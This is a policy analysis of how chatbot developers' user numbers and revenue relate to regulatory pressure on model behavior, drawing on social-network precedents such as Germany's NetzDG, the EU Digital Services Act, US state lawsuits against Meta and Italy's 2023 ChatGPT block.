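# How commercial success changes the regulatory pressure on AI developers' model behavior

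## Why success might raise the pressure, or lower it

The companies that develop chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude decide, as far as their training methods allow, which requests a chatbot refuses, how it treats a user in distress and what it says about politics. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, governments have begun to press developers over these decisions through laws, investigations, lawsuits and blocks. Commercial success may increase this pressure, leaving a developer less free to choose how its model behaves as more people come to rely on it, or it may protect the developer and give it more freedom.

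Nine cases bear on the question. One is social networks, which went through a similar history before chatbots existed. Two involve ChatGPT, one in the European Union and one in the US states. The other six are companion chatbots, designed for friendship, romance or emotional support; Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company; the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek outside China; China's own rules for generative AI; California's law on the most advanced models; and Anthropic's dealings with the US federal government.

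### Behavior, target and pressure

Model behavior is how an AI model responds and acts when people use it, including what it refuses to do. An alignment target is the behavior and values a developer trains the model to have. Developers often publish a document describing this target, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

A model's behavior can differ from what its developer wants it to do, and the developer can measure the gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company revised its Model Spec to make some goals more explicit, including that the model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new version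 complied with the desired behavior 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the rates do not describe ordinary use, but they show that rewriting the document and changing the model are separate tasks. A company under pressure may do either, or it may leave both alone and add a safeguard around the model, such as an age check.

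Regulatory pressure means the laws, investigations, lawsuits, official letters, bans and contract terms that public authorities use to push a developer to change. A bereaved family's lawsuit is not included, though it may well lead an authority to act.

### Three measures of success

A chatbot can succeed in users, in revenue or in market share, and the three do not always go together.

ChatGPT has the largest published user count. Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, put it at 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). A month later, OpenAI told reporters that more than 100 million of its users pay, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a report by the Chinese news site DoNews that cites Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026) in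 *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Its weekly count must be smaller by an unknown amount, because some monthly users don't open the app every week.

AI developers' revenues are hard to compare because companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that two figures for OpenAI circulated in autumn 2026 because of this difference, $50 billion a year by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic reported about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).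 All of these figures are run rates, meaning recent sales projected over a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion ten months earlier, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*, so it grew ninefold.

The available figures on market share come from the market leader, OpenAI. In *Accelerating the next phase of AI*, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, the company claimed that ChatGPT drew six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. It also claimed, in a single sentence, that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest app and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined, which would give ChatGPT four-fifths of the total time. Both time claims can be true only if the remaining apps have almost no use, so one should treat these numbers as rough.

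Still, the contrast between the companies is large enough to hold even if the figures are imprecise. If OpenAI is right about visits, no rival app, including Claude, had more than a sixth as many as ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, now earns more than OpenAI under either accounting method. We would therefore expect OpenAI to face the most pressure if pressure depends on how many people are exposed to a company's models, but Anthropic if it depends on wealth.

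A law that applies above a certain company revenue would cover Google however badly Gemini sold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half of it from search and related business, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If the law counted users instead, it would cover a free chatbot with enough users even if the chatbot earned nothing.

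### The case that success raises pressure

The simplest argument is that harm grows with use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That month OpenAI (2025) gave its audience as more than 800 million weekly users. Multiplying the two, and then repeating the step with the count for late 2026, gives:

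- October 2025: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week
- November and December 2026: 1.2 billion × 0.0015 = 1.8 million people a week

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* made the first of these calculations at the time. It also used OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania to calculate a total of 560,000 people. The same percentage of 1.2 billion users is 840,000.

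The newer totals assume that the rate has stayed the same for a year, but OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. To catch a useful share of the real cases, OpenAI also accepts some false alarms, and when a condition is rare these can outnumber the cases correctly detected. False alarms inflate the estimates, though missed cases offset some of that effect.

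More importantly, 1.8 million is not a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would be in distress if the product did not exist, and some may get help from it. A better measure of what a regulator should worry about is a product of three terms:

bad answers = N × p × f

The number of bad answers in sensitive conversations is the product of the number of users, the rate at which each user has such conversations, and the share of answers that fall short of what the model should have said. OpenAI estimated that its autumn 2025 changes cut that share by 65% for self-harm and suicide. The number of users has since grown by half. If the rate per user has held steady and the improvement has lasted, the number of bad answers is now 1.5 × 0.35, or a little over half, of what it would have been at the October 2025 user count without the changes. The number of users would have to almost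 triple from that count to cancel the improvement.

So the multiplication implies that more users mean more harm if the model behaves as before. A developer that improves the model's behavior quickly enough can grow without doing more damage. It may not get credit for this, because authorities can read N in the newspaper and hear about tragedies, but they learn about f largely from the company.

Commercial success can raise regulatory pressure by making a developer more visible. Officials, reporters and voters use the leading chatbots themselves, and a failure in a well-known product makes a better story than the same failure in an obscure one. An agency with a small staff also has a good reason to pursue the largest developers first, since one settlement with OpenAI changes more chatbot conversations than a dozen with small firms.

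Commercial success may also raise the pressure because a large firm can afford both larger fines and the work that an authority wants done. More than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300, contributed to OpenAI's 2025 changes. Such work costs about the same however many people use the result. A hypothetical $100 million safety program would cost about eight cents per user for a service with 1.2 billion users, and $10 per user for one with 10 million. Legislators who don't want to drive start-ups out of business therefore have a reason to require more of the largest firms.

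The accounting scholars Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman gave the classic statement of the link between company size and politics in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978). Politicians can take wealth from companies through taxes, regulation and antitrust action, and high reported profits give them an excuse. On this view, now known as the political cost hypothesis, managers of large firms should want to look less profitable than they are. Watts and Zimmerman tested it on letters companies sent to the US accounting standard-setter about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Among firms whose reported earnings would have fallen under the proposal, larger ones were more likely to support it.

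That is evidence about what managers fear, not direct evidence about what governments do. AI developers also do not currently behave like the firms in the study. The $70 billion figure for OpenAI came from information the company shared with investors who wanted a comparison with Anthropic, and it made OpenAI look bigger. Perhaps the need to raise money outweighs political caution for now. If the hypothesis is right, the effect should be stronger once these companies report steady profits.

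### The case that success protects

A company's many users are also voters, and they may not want the government to interfere. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) used the term "platform power" for the influence of companies that control how very many consumers reach goods, services and information. They argued that policymakers defer to such companies mainly because consumers are loyal to them, rather than because of lobbying, campaign contributions or the threat to take investment elsewhere, which is the traditional source of business power. If a politician restricts one of these services, millions of people lose something at once and know whom to blame.

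Companies can turn this latent support into a campaign. *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Good Authority's interview with Thelen, gives the examples of Uber, which relied on its riders' loyalty in a fight over drivers' rights, and Google, which used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would have made it pay for news.

Platform power may carry over only partly to chatbots. ChatGPT clearly has enough users, but a person who loses one chatbot can open another the same afternoon. Google's search engine was harder to replace in Australia, so the users of any single chatbot have less reason to fight for it. Platform power should also protect a developer against some demands much more than others. Users may resist a ban, or a rule that makes the model refuse harmless questions, but they probably wouldn't protest against better treatment of suicidal teenagers.

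*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes the strategy of companies such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law was a large part of the business plan. Such a company enters a legal gray area without asking permission and grows as fast as it can, so that it is "too big to ban" by the time the authorities respond. It then enlists its users to help change the law. Chatbot developers do not need to change the law to exist, as Uber did in many cities, but speed gives them the same advantage, because a chatbot can now spread faster than Facebook did and legislatures have not become faster. ChatGPT took under four years to reach a billion weekly users, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

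A third argument comes from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry can acquire from the state in exchange for votes and campaign funds. An industry gains a great deal from a favorable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Stigler expected rich industries to be regulated, but by rules that suited them, above all rules that keep competitors out. By this argument, a successful AI developer might welcome an expensive duty to test and report if a smaller rival could not afford it.

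### What each account predicts

| Account | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows with use | Authorities act after user numbers rise, and their demands concern the harm in question | Severe action against a service with few users |
| Visibility and political cost (Watts and Zimmerman) | Action concentrates on famous and profitable developers, even where lesser-known models behave worse | Authorities pursue obscure companies just as readily |
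| Ability to pay | Rich firms carry heavier duties, and small ones get exemptions | The same duties for everyone |
| Platform power (Culpepper and Thelen) | Authorities avoid measures that many users would notice and resent | A popular service disappears and few people protest |
| Too big to ban (Pollman and Barry) | Bans come early or not at all, and officials later negotiate | A lasting block on a service after years of growth |
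| Industry influence (Stigler) | Rules multiply, and they suit established firms | Large developers fight a rule and lose |

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because success could raise the number of official demands while making the harshest ones less likely. A small service might face no action for a year and then be banned, while a giant might face twenty investigations at once with no real risk of closure. One has to consider the frequency of action separately from its severity, because a count of all official actions would suggest that success raises pressure, while a count of bans alone would suggest the reverse.

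### Triggers other than size

A trigger is a fact that sets off official action. A user count or a revenue figure can be a trigger, but there are at least five other candidates.

Incidents are the most obvious source of regulatory pressure. A death or a scandal may bring in an authority whatever the size of the service, but larger services tend to have more incidents. If, for illustration, a chatbot causes an average of one nationally reported tragedy per 100 million users per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−N/100 million), where N is the number of users. That is about 10% for a service with 10 million users and practically 100% for one with 1.2 billion. If the smaller service is twenty times as risky per user, its chance rises to about 86%. An official who reacts only to incidents will therefore seem to react to size when products are equally safe, and to the type of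 product when they are not.

Regulators can make even a small service a priority if it has vulnerable users, especially children. Having vulnerable users is also related to size, because a product that reaches a large part of the population will reach many children, whether or not its developer wants them as users.

A model's capabilities can give regulators a reason to act even before it has users, for example if it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Some laws estimate capability from the amount of computation used in training, and computation costs money. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Companies that earn more can build more capable models, so capability rises with revenue.

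Foreign ownership raises questions about where users' data goes and which government can influence the model's answers. But authorities rarely concern themselves with a foreign app that has few users, so here too, adoption probably has to come before regulatory pressure.

A company's political positions may also matter. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list a wide range of possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage shows little more than that Anthropic considers this risk worth naming.

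Nine cases are too few to cleanly separate the effect of size from the five rival explanations. Even if each of these six factors were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases are also not independent, because two concern the same product and officials in one country read about what officials in another have done. Chatbot use and political interest in AI have both risen since 2022, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Finally, authorities acted in all nine cases, so finding out how often products grow large without such action would require a sample that includes some that did.

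A few cases can rule out strong claims. One small service under severe pressure is enough to show that commercial success is not necessary for it. The order of events and the wording of official documents can also help show what caused the pressure. For example, a law may state a user threshold, or a letter may cite a particular death. A stated reason is better evidence than a guess, though officials do not always give their real reasons.

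### What to compare

Six facts make the cases comparable:

- Adoption when authorities first acted, using the published count closest to that date. Today's figures would make every survivor look large from the start.
- The time between launch and first action.
- The trigger, as the authority described it and, where this differs, as the order of events suggests.
- The legal instrument, from a letter that a company may ignore to an order that removes the product.
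- The behavior that the authority demanded.
- The result: a change in the model, in the written target or in who may use the product, or no change at all.

The behavior demanded needs the most careful description, because pressure can push a model in different directions. Some demands restrict the model, such as a ban on discussing methods of suicide with a child. Others loosen restrictions, as when a public-sector customer wants a model to carry out tasks that the developer's own rules forbid. A disclosure demand may require the company to publish its safety tests, or the chatbot to tell users that it is a machine, without changing the model's other behavior. Finally, an authority may require answers that follow an official view, for instance on a disputed border or a ruling party's record.

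These demands differ in kind as well as in severity. A developer can meet a duty to disclose without retraining its model. But if one authority restricts a behavior and another demands looser limits on it, the developer cannot satisfy both with one model. An official view in one country may be false or offensive in another, which leaves the developer to choose between offering separate versions and withdrawing. If success draws the attention of more authorities, such conflicts should become more common, even if no authority asks for more than it would have asked of a smaller company.

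## Social networks: duties that begin at a user count, and lawsuits that came later

Facebook had a billion users ten years before ChatGPT existed, so social networks offer the longest record of how governments treat a popular service whose behavior they dislike. For a social network, the counterpart of model behavior is which posts it removes, which it recommends, and how hard it works to keep people looking at them. European legislators wrote laws whose heaviest duties begin at a fixed number of users. US law has no such threshold, and state attorneys general sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under consumer-protection laws that apply to companies of any size.

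### Germany's line at two million users

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, was a response to hate speech on Facebook and Twitter about the more than 1.3 million refugees who entered the country in 2015 and 2016. In August 2015 the justice minister, Heiko Maas, demanded in an open letter that the companies enforce existing German law. He thought they did too little and presented a draft law in March 2017, according to *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024). Parliament passed it that year, and penalties took effect on January 1, 2018.

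The Act covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, or about one account for every forty residents. These included Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, as well as services such as Pinterest, SoundCloud and Jodel, a German app for anonymous local posts. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove an obviously illegal post and, as a rule, seven days to remove any other illegal post. Companies that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to €50 million. The Act made large companies responsible for acting quickly on offenses already in the criminal code, and it created no new speech crimes. According to The Future of Free Speech's *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* (2023), one argument for the Act was that private lawsuits could put pressure on platforms over copyright but not over hate speech.

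Critics expected companies to delete too much. A network risked a large fine for leaving illegal posts up but no penalty for deleting legal ones, so deletion was the safe choice in doubtful cases. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* describes the model as coercing intermediaries into censoring their users, whereas older laws coerced the speakers. An early study by the Counter Extremism Project and CEPS, *Germany's NetzDG*, found that the Act had not led to mass removal requests, and that its effects fell between what supporters had hoped for and what critics had feared.

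It is still hard to say how much legal speech the networks removed. Measuring it would require the deleted posts and a legal judgment on each, and outsiders had little more than the networks' own reports. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, analyzed the first of these reports and found little useful information in them. Kneschke, Michnic and colleagues examined Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and had to work out what would count as over-blocking from such reports and earlier studies.

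Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz collected every tweet containing the word "refugee" and scored it with Google software that estimates, roughly, what fraction of readers would find a text offensive. Scores fell by 19% among the users who had been most toxic before the law, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. The researchers could see only tweets that had not been deleted, so the drop reflects both deletion and users' restraint. But they found no sign that users had withdrawn from controversial political subjects, which might have happened if companies were deleting legal opinions on a large scale. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, also found less hate speech in German tweets about migration.

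Because the Act covers only services with more than two million users, people whose posts are removed can move to smaller ones. To look for such a move, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared web traffic to covered and uncovered services in Germany and other Western countries. They found that the Act raised the number of unique users of covered services by 8.1%, perhaps because stricter moderation attracted people whom hate speech had kept away. But the total could have risen even if the angriest users left for smaller services, as long as a larger number of ordinary users arrived.

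### How a service enters the EU's strictest tier

The EU took the idea much further in the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022. The DSA has since replaced most of the German law. Any service that hosts users' content, whatever its size, must let people report illegal material and must give reasons when it removes content. Online platforms, which spread such content to the public, must also handle complaints about their decisions, label advertising and protect minors. Firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from most of these additional duties. National authorities enforce the rules for services outside the top tier (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

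The top tier begins at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which is 10% of its population. A service enters it as follows:

1. The company counts its users. Anyone who looks at content on the service during a month counts, with or without an account or a purchase, and the company averages the monthly figures over six months.
2. It publishes the average at least every six months.
3. If the average reaches 45 million, the European Commission designates the service as a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The Commission may also use other information, so a company cannot stay out simply by counting low.
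4. The extra duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated Reddit, the games platform Roblox, and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. The law firm Slaughter and May puts the reported average user numbers at 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, and counts 28 services in the tier. Roblox is less than 4% over the threshold. With two million fewer users, it would have kept its lighter duties, even though its games and the children playing them would have been much the same.

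The central duties are in Articles 34 and 35. Article 34 requires a designated service to assess systemic risks, meaning risks to society that come from its design or its use. It must do this every year, and also before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law names four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
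- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires the company to take measures against the risks found. The company chooses the measures, which may include changes to its recommendation algorithm, moderation or advertising, but they must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. Independent auditors check its compliance each year. The company must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to data and pay the Commission an annual fee.

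A December 2026 case shows how the Commission tests such an assessment. In the press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. Its preliminary findings under Article 34 were that Meta had not properly analyzed known tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to recommend an investment. Under Article 35, it found that Meta had recognized the risk but left it largely unchanged through four annual reports. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers, exchanging warnings with banks and training the staff who review advertisements. These measures concern how Meta manages the risk rather than which specific advertisements it should delete.

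### Disputes over the count

Several companies have gone to court to get out of the tier. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that it was a hybrid service because it sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, RTÉ reported. On that view, only people who had seen the other sellers' offers should count. The EU's General Court disagreed in September 2025, ruling that the Commission could count all of Zalando's more than 83 million users because the company could not tell which of them had seen those offers.

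Amazon challenged the threshold itself. The General Court dismissed that challenge too and accepted that a marketplace with more than 45 million users may pose systemic risks, according to the press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025). Both companies have appealed.

The annual fee depends on user numbers. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled a fee decision because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

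A service leaves the tier if it stays below 45 million users for a full year. The Commission designated Stripchat, a pornography streaming site, in 2023 and withdrew the designation in 2025. Its operator, Technius, nevertheless asked the General Court to annul the original decision, arguing that new data showed the site had never had enough users, as Brandstätter reported in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (2025). The court rejected the challenge in October 2026. It did treat the dispute as live, since InfoEUROPA's summary, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), lists the operator's continuing interest in the case among the points decided. Stripchat also remained under scrutiny after losing users. Brandstätter noted that, at the time of the hearing, the Commission was investigating it and three other adult sites under the DSA.

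### The enforcement record

The Commission named the first very large services in April 2023, but it did not fine one until December 5, 2025, when it ordered X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to impersonation and other scams, its advertising archive was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted data. None of the breaches concerned which posts X removed or left up. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

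The Commission then imposed larger fines on Chinese marketplaces. After penalizing Temu, it fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. This was the largest DSA fine up to then (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). The same month, the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook violated the Act through addictive design, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). It issued its finding on fraudulent advertisements in December, more than two and a half years after opening its investigation of Meta.

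A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change its practices. If it does not, the fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and further penalties can follow if it ignores the decision. A ban is much harder to impose. Peers explains that the company must essentially have refused to remove illegal content, and that a court must be involved.

The user count determines which services owe the duties, but not which ones the Commission punishes. X, Temu and AliExpress have fewer European users than YouTube or Facebook. If the Commission had started with the largest services, it would have fined Google and Meta first.

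### Lawsuits without a threshold

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Some of it concerned Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Two months later a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation, and in October 2023 the attorneys general of 42 jurisdictions sued Meta, most of them in a joint federal case.

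The plaintiffs suing Meta relied on consumer-protection law. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes their theory as saying that a company may not put a dangerous product on the market and then lie about it. The eight states suing OpenAI adopted the same theory. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the complaint alleged that Meta had designed features that drove excessive use by young people, misled the public about the danger, and illegally collected data from children under 13.

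New Mexico filed its own case on December 5, 2023, and got to trial first. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. The jury had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. It then set a penalty for each:

75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375 million

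The amount per violation was the highest the law allowed. In August 2026, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had also created a public nuisance, the legal term for a harm to the community at large. The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the damage, bringing the total to $942 million.

The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also requires changes to the product for five years. Users under 18 in New Mexico may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together, or about three hours a day. Meta must hide like counts from them by default and stop most notifications at night and during school. One order directly concerns model behavior and requires Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with minors, or simulating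 such conversations about minors with adults. Meta had said it was surprised that people did not use the chatbots as intended, but the judge considered misuse by teenagers entirely foreseeable.

The judge refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm, autoplay or infinite scroll, although the evidence showed that they contributed to compulsive use. Such orders would probably have violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The judge also worried about fairness, because Meta was the only company in the case and its competitors use the same features. Strict age checks at Meta alone, for example, would predictably have driven users to other platforms. The German traffic figures don't contradict this, because the German law covered all the large networks at once and required them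 to remove hateful posts, which can make a service more pleasant in a way that age checks cannot.

The order applies only in New Mexico. It set no deadline for the new features, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### The settlement of August 2026

The joint federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, with 29 states taking part. Meta settled in the second week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reported that, by Meta's own calculation, a loss could have cost the company as much as $1.4 trillion because the penalties multiply with the number of young users. The settlement covered every state except New Mexico and Florida. A federal judge approved the main part, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety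 lawsuit* (2026).

The $18 billion figure is a maximum. Meta owes the states in the main agreement $12.19 billion over ten years, which rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms and make their own payments. Texas negotiated separately for up to $1 billion. The unconditional $12.19 billion comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 2% of Meta's 2025 profit, which WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* puts at roughly $60 billion. Meta's shares rose on the day of the announcement.

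The product changes apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- a block on both apps between midnight and 6 a.m., also under parental control
- muted notifications during school hours
- the choice of a feed without personalized recommendations, and of switching autoplay off
- hidden like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
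- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content
- stronger age checks, and an independent auditor who reports to the states

Private messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Most of the terms last ten years, but the initial commitment to those two restrictions is only five years.

The agreement goes further than the New Mexico judgment. It sets a shorter daily limit and includes a choice of feed, which affects the algorithm. The judge in Santa Fe had declined to intervene in the algorithm three weeks earlier, but a company can agree to things a court might not be able to order. In the EU, the DSA has required Facebook and Instagram to offer a feed without profiling since 2023, as it does for every service in the top tier.

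The time limits seem to be evidence against the idea of platform power, because 48 states demanded them even though millions of users will notice and resent them. But most of those users are too young to vote, and their parents, who can vote, may switch the limits off.

Meta announced the deal in a statement, *Meta's Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), whose subtitle called on TikTok and YouTube to join. The company argued that teenagers who are restricted in one app move to another. Under the contract, about 30% of the money, or $5.3 billion, becomes due only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay a matching amount. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on each company. If the competitors sign, Meta's daily limit also falls to one hour per app and its night block grows to nine hours.

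Meta was therefore asking its competitors to do something that would cost Meta another $5.3 billion. Either it considers equal restrictions worth that much, or it doubts that its competitors will agree. It told investors to expect a charge of about $10 billion, which is less than the unconditional payments alone, so it does not appear to have counted on paying the additional $5.3 billion. The request fits Stigler's account of industry influence only in part, because YouTube and TikTok are already established and Meta could not hope to keep them out of the market.

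### Did size cause the action?

| | German Act | Digital Services Act | US state lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption at first action | More than 2 million registered users in Germany | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | About 3 billion monthly Facebook users worldwide |
| Time since launch | 13 years for Facebook | 19 years for Facebook, under 5 for TikTok in the EU | 19 years for Facebook |
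| Trigger | Hate speech during the arrival of refugees | The user count | Leaked research and alleged harm to children |
| Instrument | Law with fines of up to €50 million | Law with fines of up to 6% of turnover | Lawsuits, a court order and a settlement |
| Behavior demanded | Fast removal of illegal posts | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Fewer features that drive use by teenagers, and honest statements about risk |
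| Result | Less toxic tweets about refugees | Fines for X, Temu and AliExpress | Time limits for minors, and payments of up to about $19 billion |

When a law sets a size threshold, crossing it triggers the duty. Roblox faces new obligations only because of its user count. That doesn't mean size prompted legislators to write the law. Facebook was already very popular in Germany before 2015. What changed that year was the content of the posts and the violence outside refugee shelters, and Maas tried persuasion before turning to legislation. The threshold then determined which companies the new law would cover.

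The US lawsuits are a better test of whether growth prompts legal action, since no rule determined when the states would act. If it did, one would expect the suits to follow a period of fast growth. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012, eleven years before the suits. According to its quarterly reports, it grew by only about 5% between autumn 2021, when the leaked research appeared, and autumn 2023, when the states sued, from 2.91 billion users to 3.05 billion.

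The figures for New Mexico show no clear trigger either. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 there between 2018 and 2024, ranging from about 135,000 to just over 250,000. In March 2024, three months after the state sued, it had 195,453. A state of 2.1 million people can hardly have that many people that age, so the data must include second accounts, visitors or false birthdays. They are still good enough to show that the state did not sue at an unusual peak.

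Meta also did not have the most young users. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which the judge cites, found that 73% of US teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. A state choosing whom to sue by teenage audience alone would have started with YouTube. According to testimony in the case, Snapchat was the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a victim's intimate images. The companies behind YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat also face many lawsuits, but Meta drew the largest coalition of states.

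What the states had against Meta was evidence of what it knew. A claim of deception needs a gap between a company's public statements and its private knowledge, and internal documents can prove one. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on many of them:

- an internal report from 2018 that described features such as autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like"
- a test from June 2019 in which 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who befriend children in order to abuse them) belonged to teenagers
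- a presentation from August 2022 in which 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use

The order of events also suggests that the documents prompted the lawsuits. The attorneys general announced their investigation two months after the leak, and they probably didn't sue until 2023 because large inquiries ordinarily take that long. Still, concern about teenagers' mental health was growing during the same years, and the US Surgeon General issued an advisory on social media and young people in 2023. Nobody can say whether the states would have sued over the harm alone, but their claim of deception would have been much weaker without evidence of what Meta knew.

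Regulatory pressure in the US also grows with the number of users, but through the size of the penalty once a case is brought. The nuisance claim required harm to the community, and the judge separately found that Meta's platforms were widely used in New Mexico. The penalty grew with the number of minors affected. A service that misled one-hundredth as many teenagers would have faced 750 violations and $3.75 million for the same conduct, and an attorney general with limited staff might never have brought the case.

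Size probably also helped create the evidence. Meta's 2020 presentation on how the teenage brain responds to its apps drew on nearly 80 of the company's own studies. A start-up would have had neither the researchers nor the findings, so a former employee would have had much less to leak. The largest AI developers now do similar research. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, though it published the number itself.

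## ChatGPT in the European Union: from a national block to designation by size

ChatGPT first went offline in a European country four months after its launch, under a privacy law that applies to companies of any size. The strictest tier of the DSA, which already covers Facebook and YouTube, will apply to ChatGPT only from January 2027, more than four years after its launch.

### The Italian order of March 2023

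On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI shut off access from Italy. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users worldwide by then, but the order's legal grounds did not depend on how many users it had.

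On March 20, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, subscribers' payment details. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the proceeding to press reports about this leak. But the order went well beyond it. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people what data it collected and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It also raised two objections closer to model behavior: ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and children could receive unsuitable answers because nobody checked their age.

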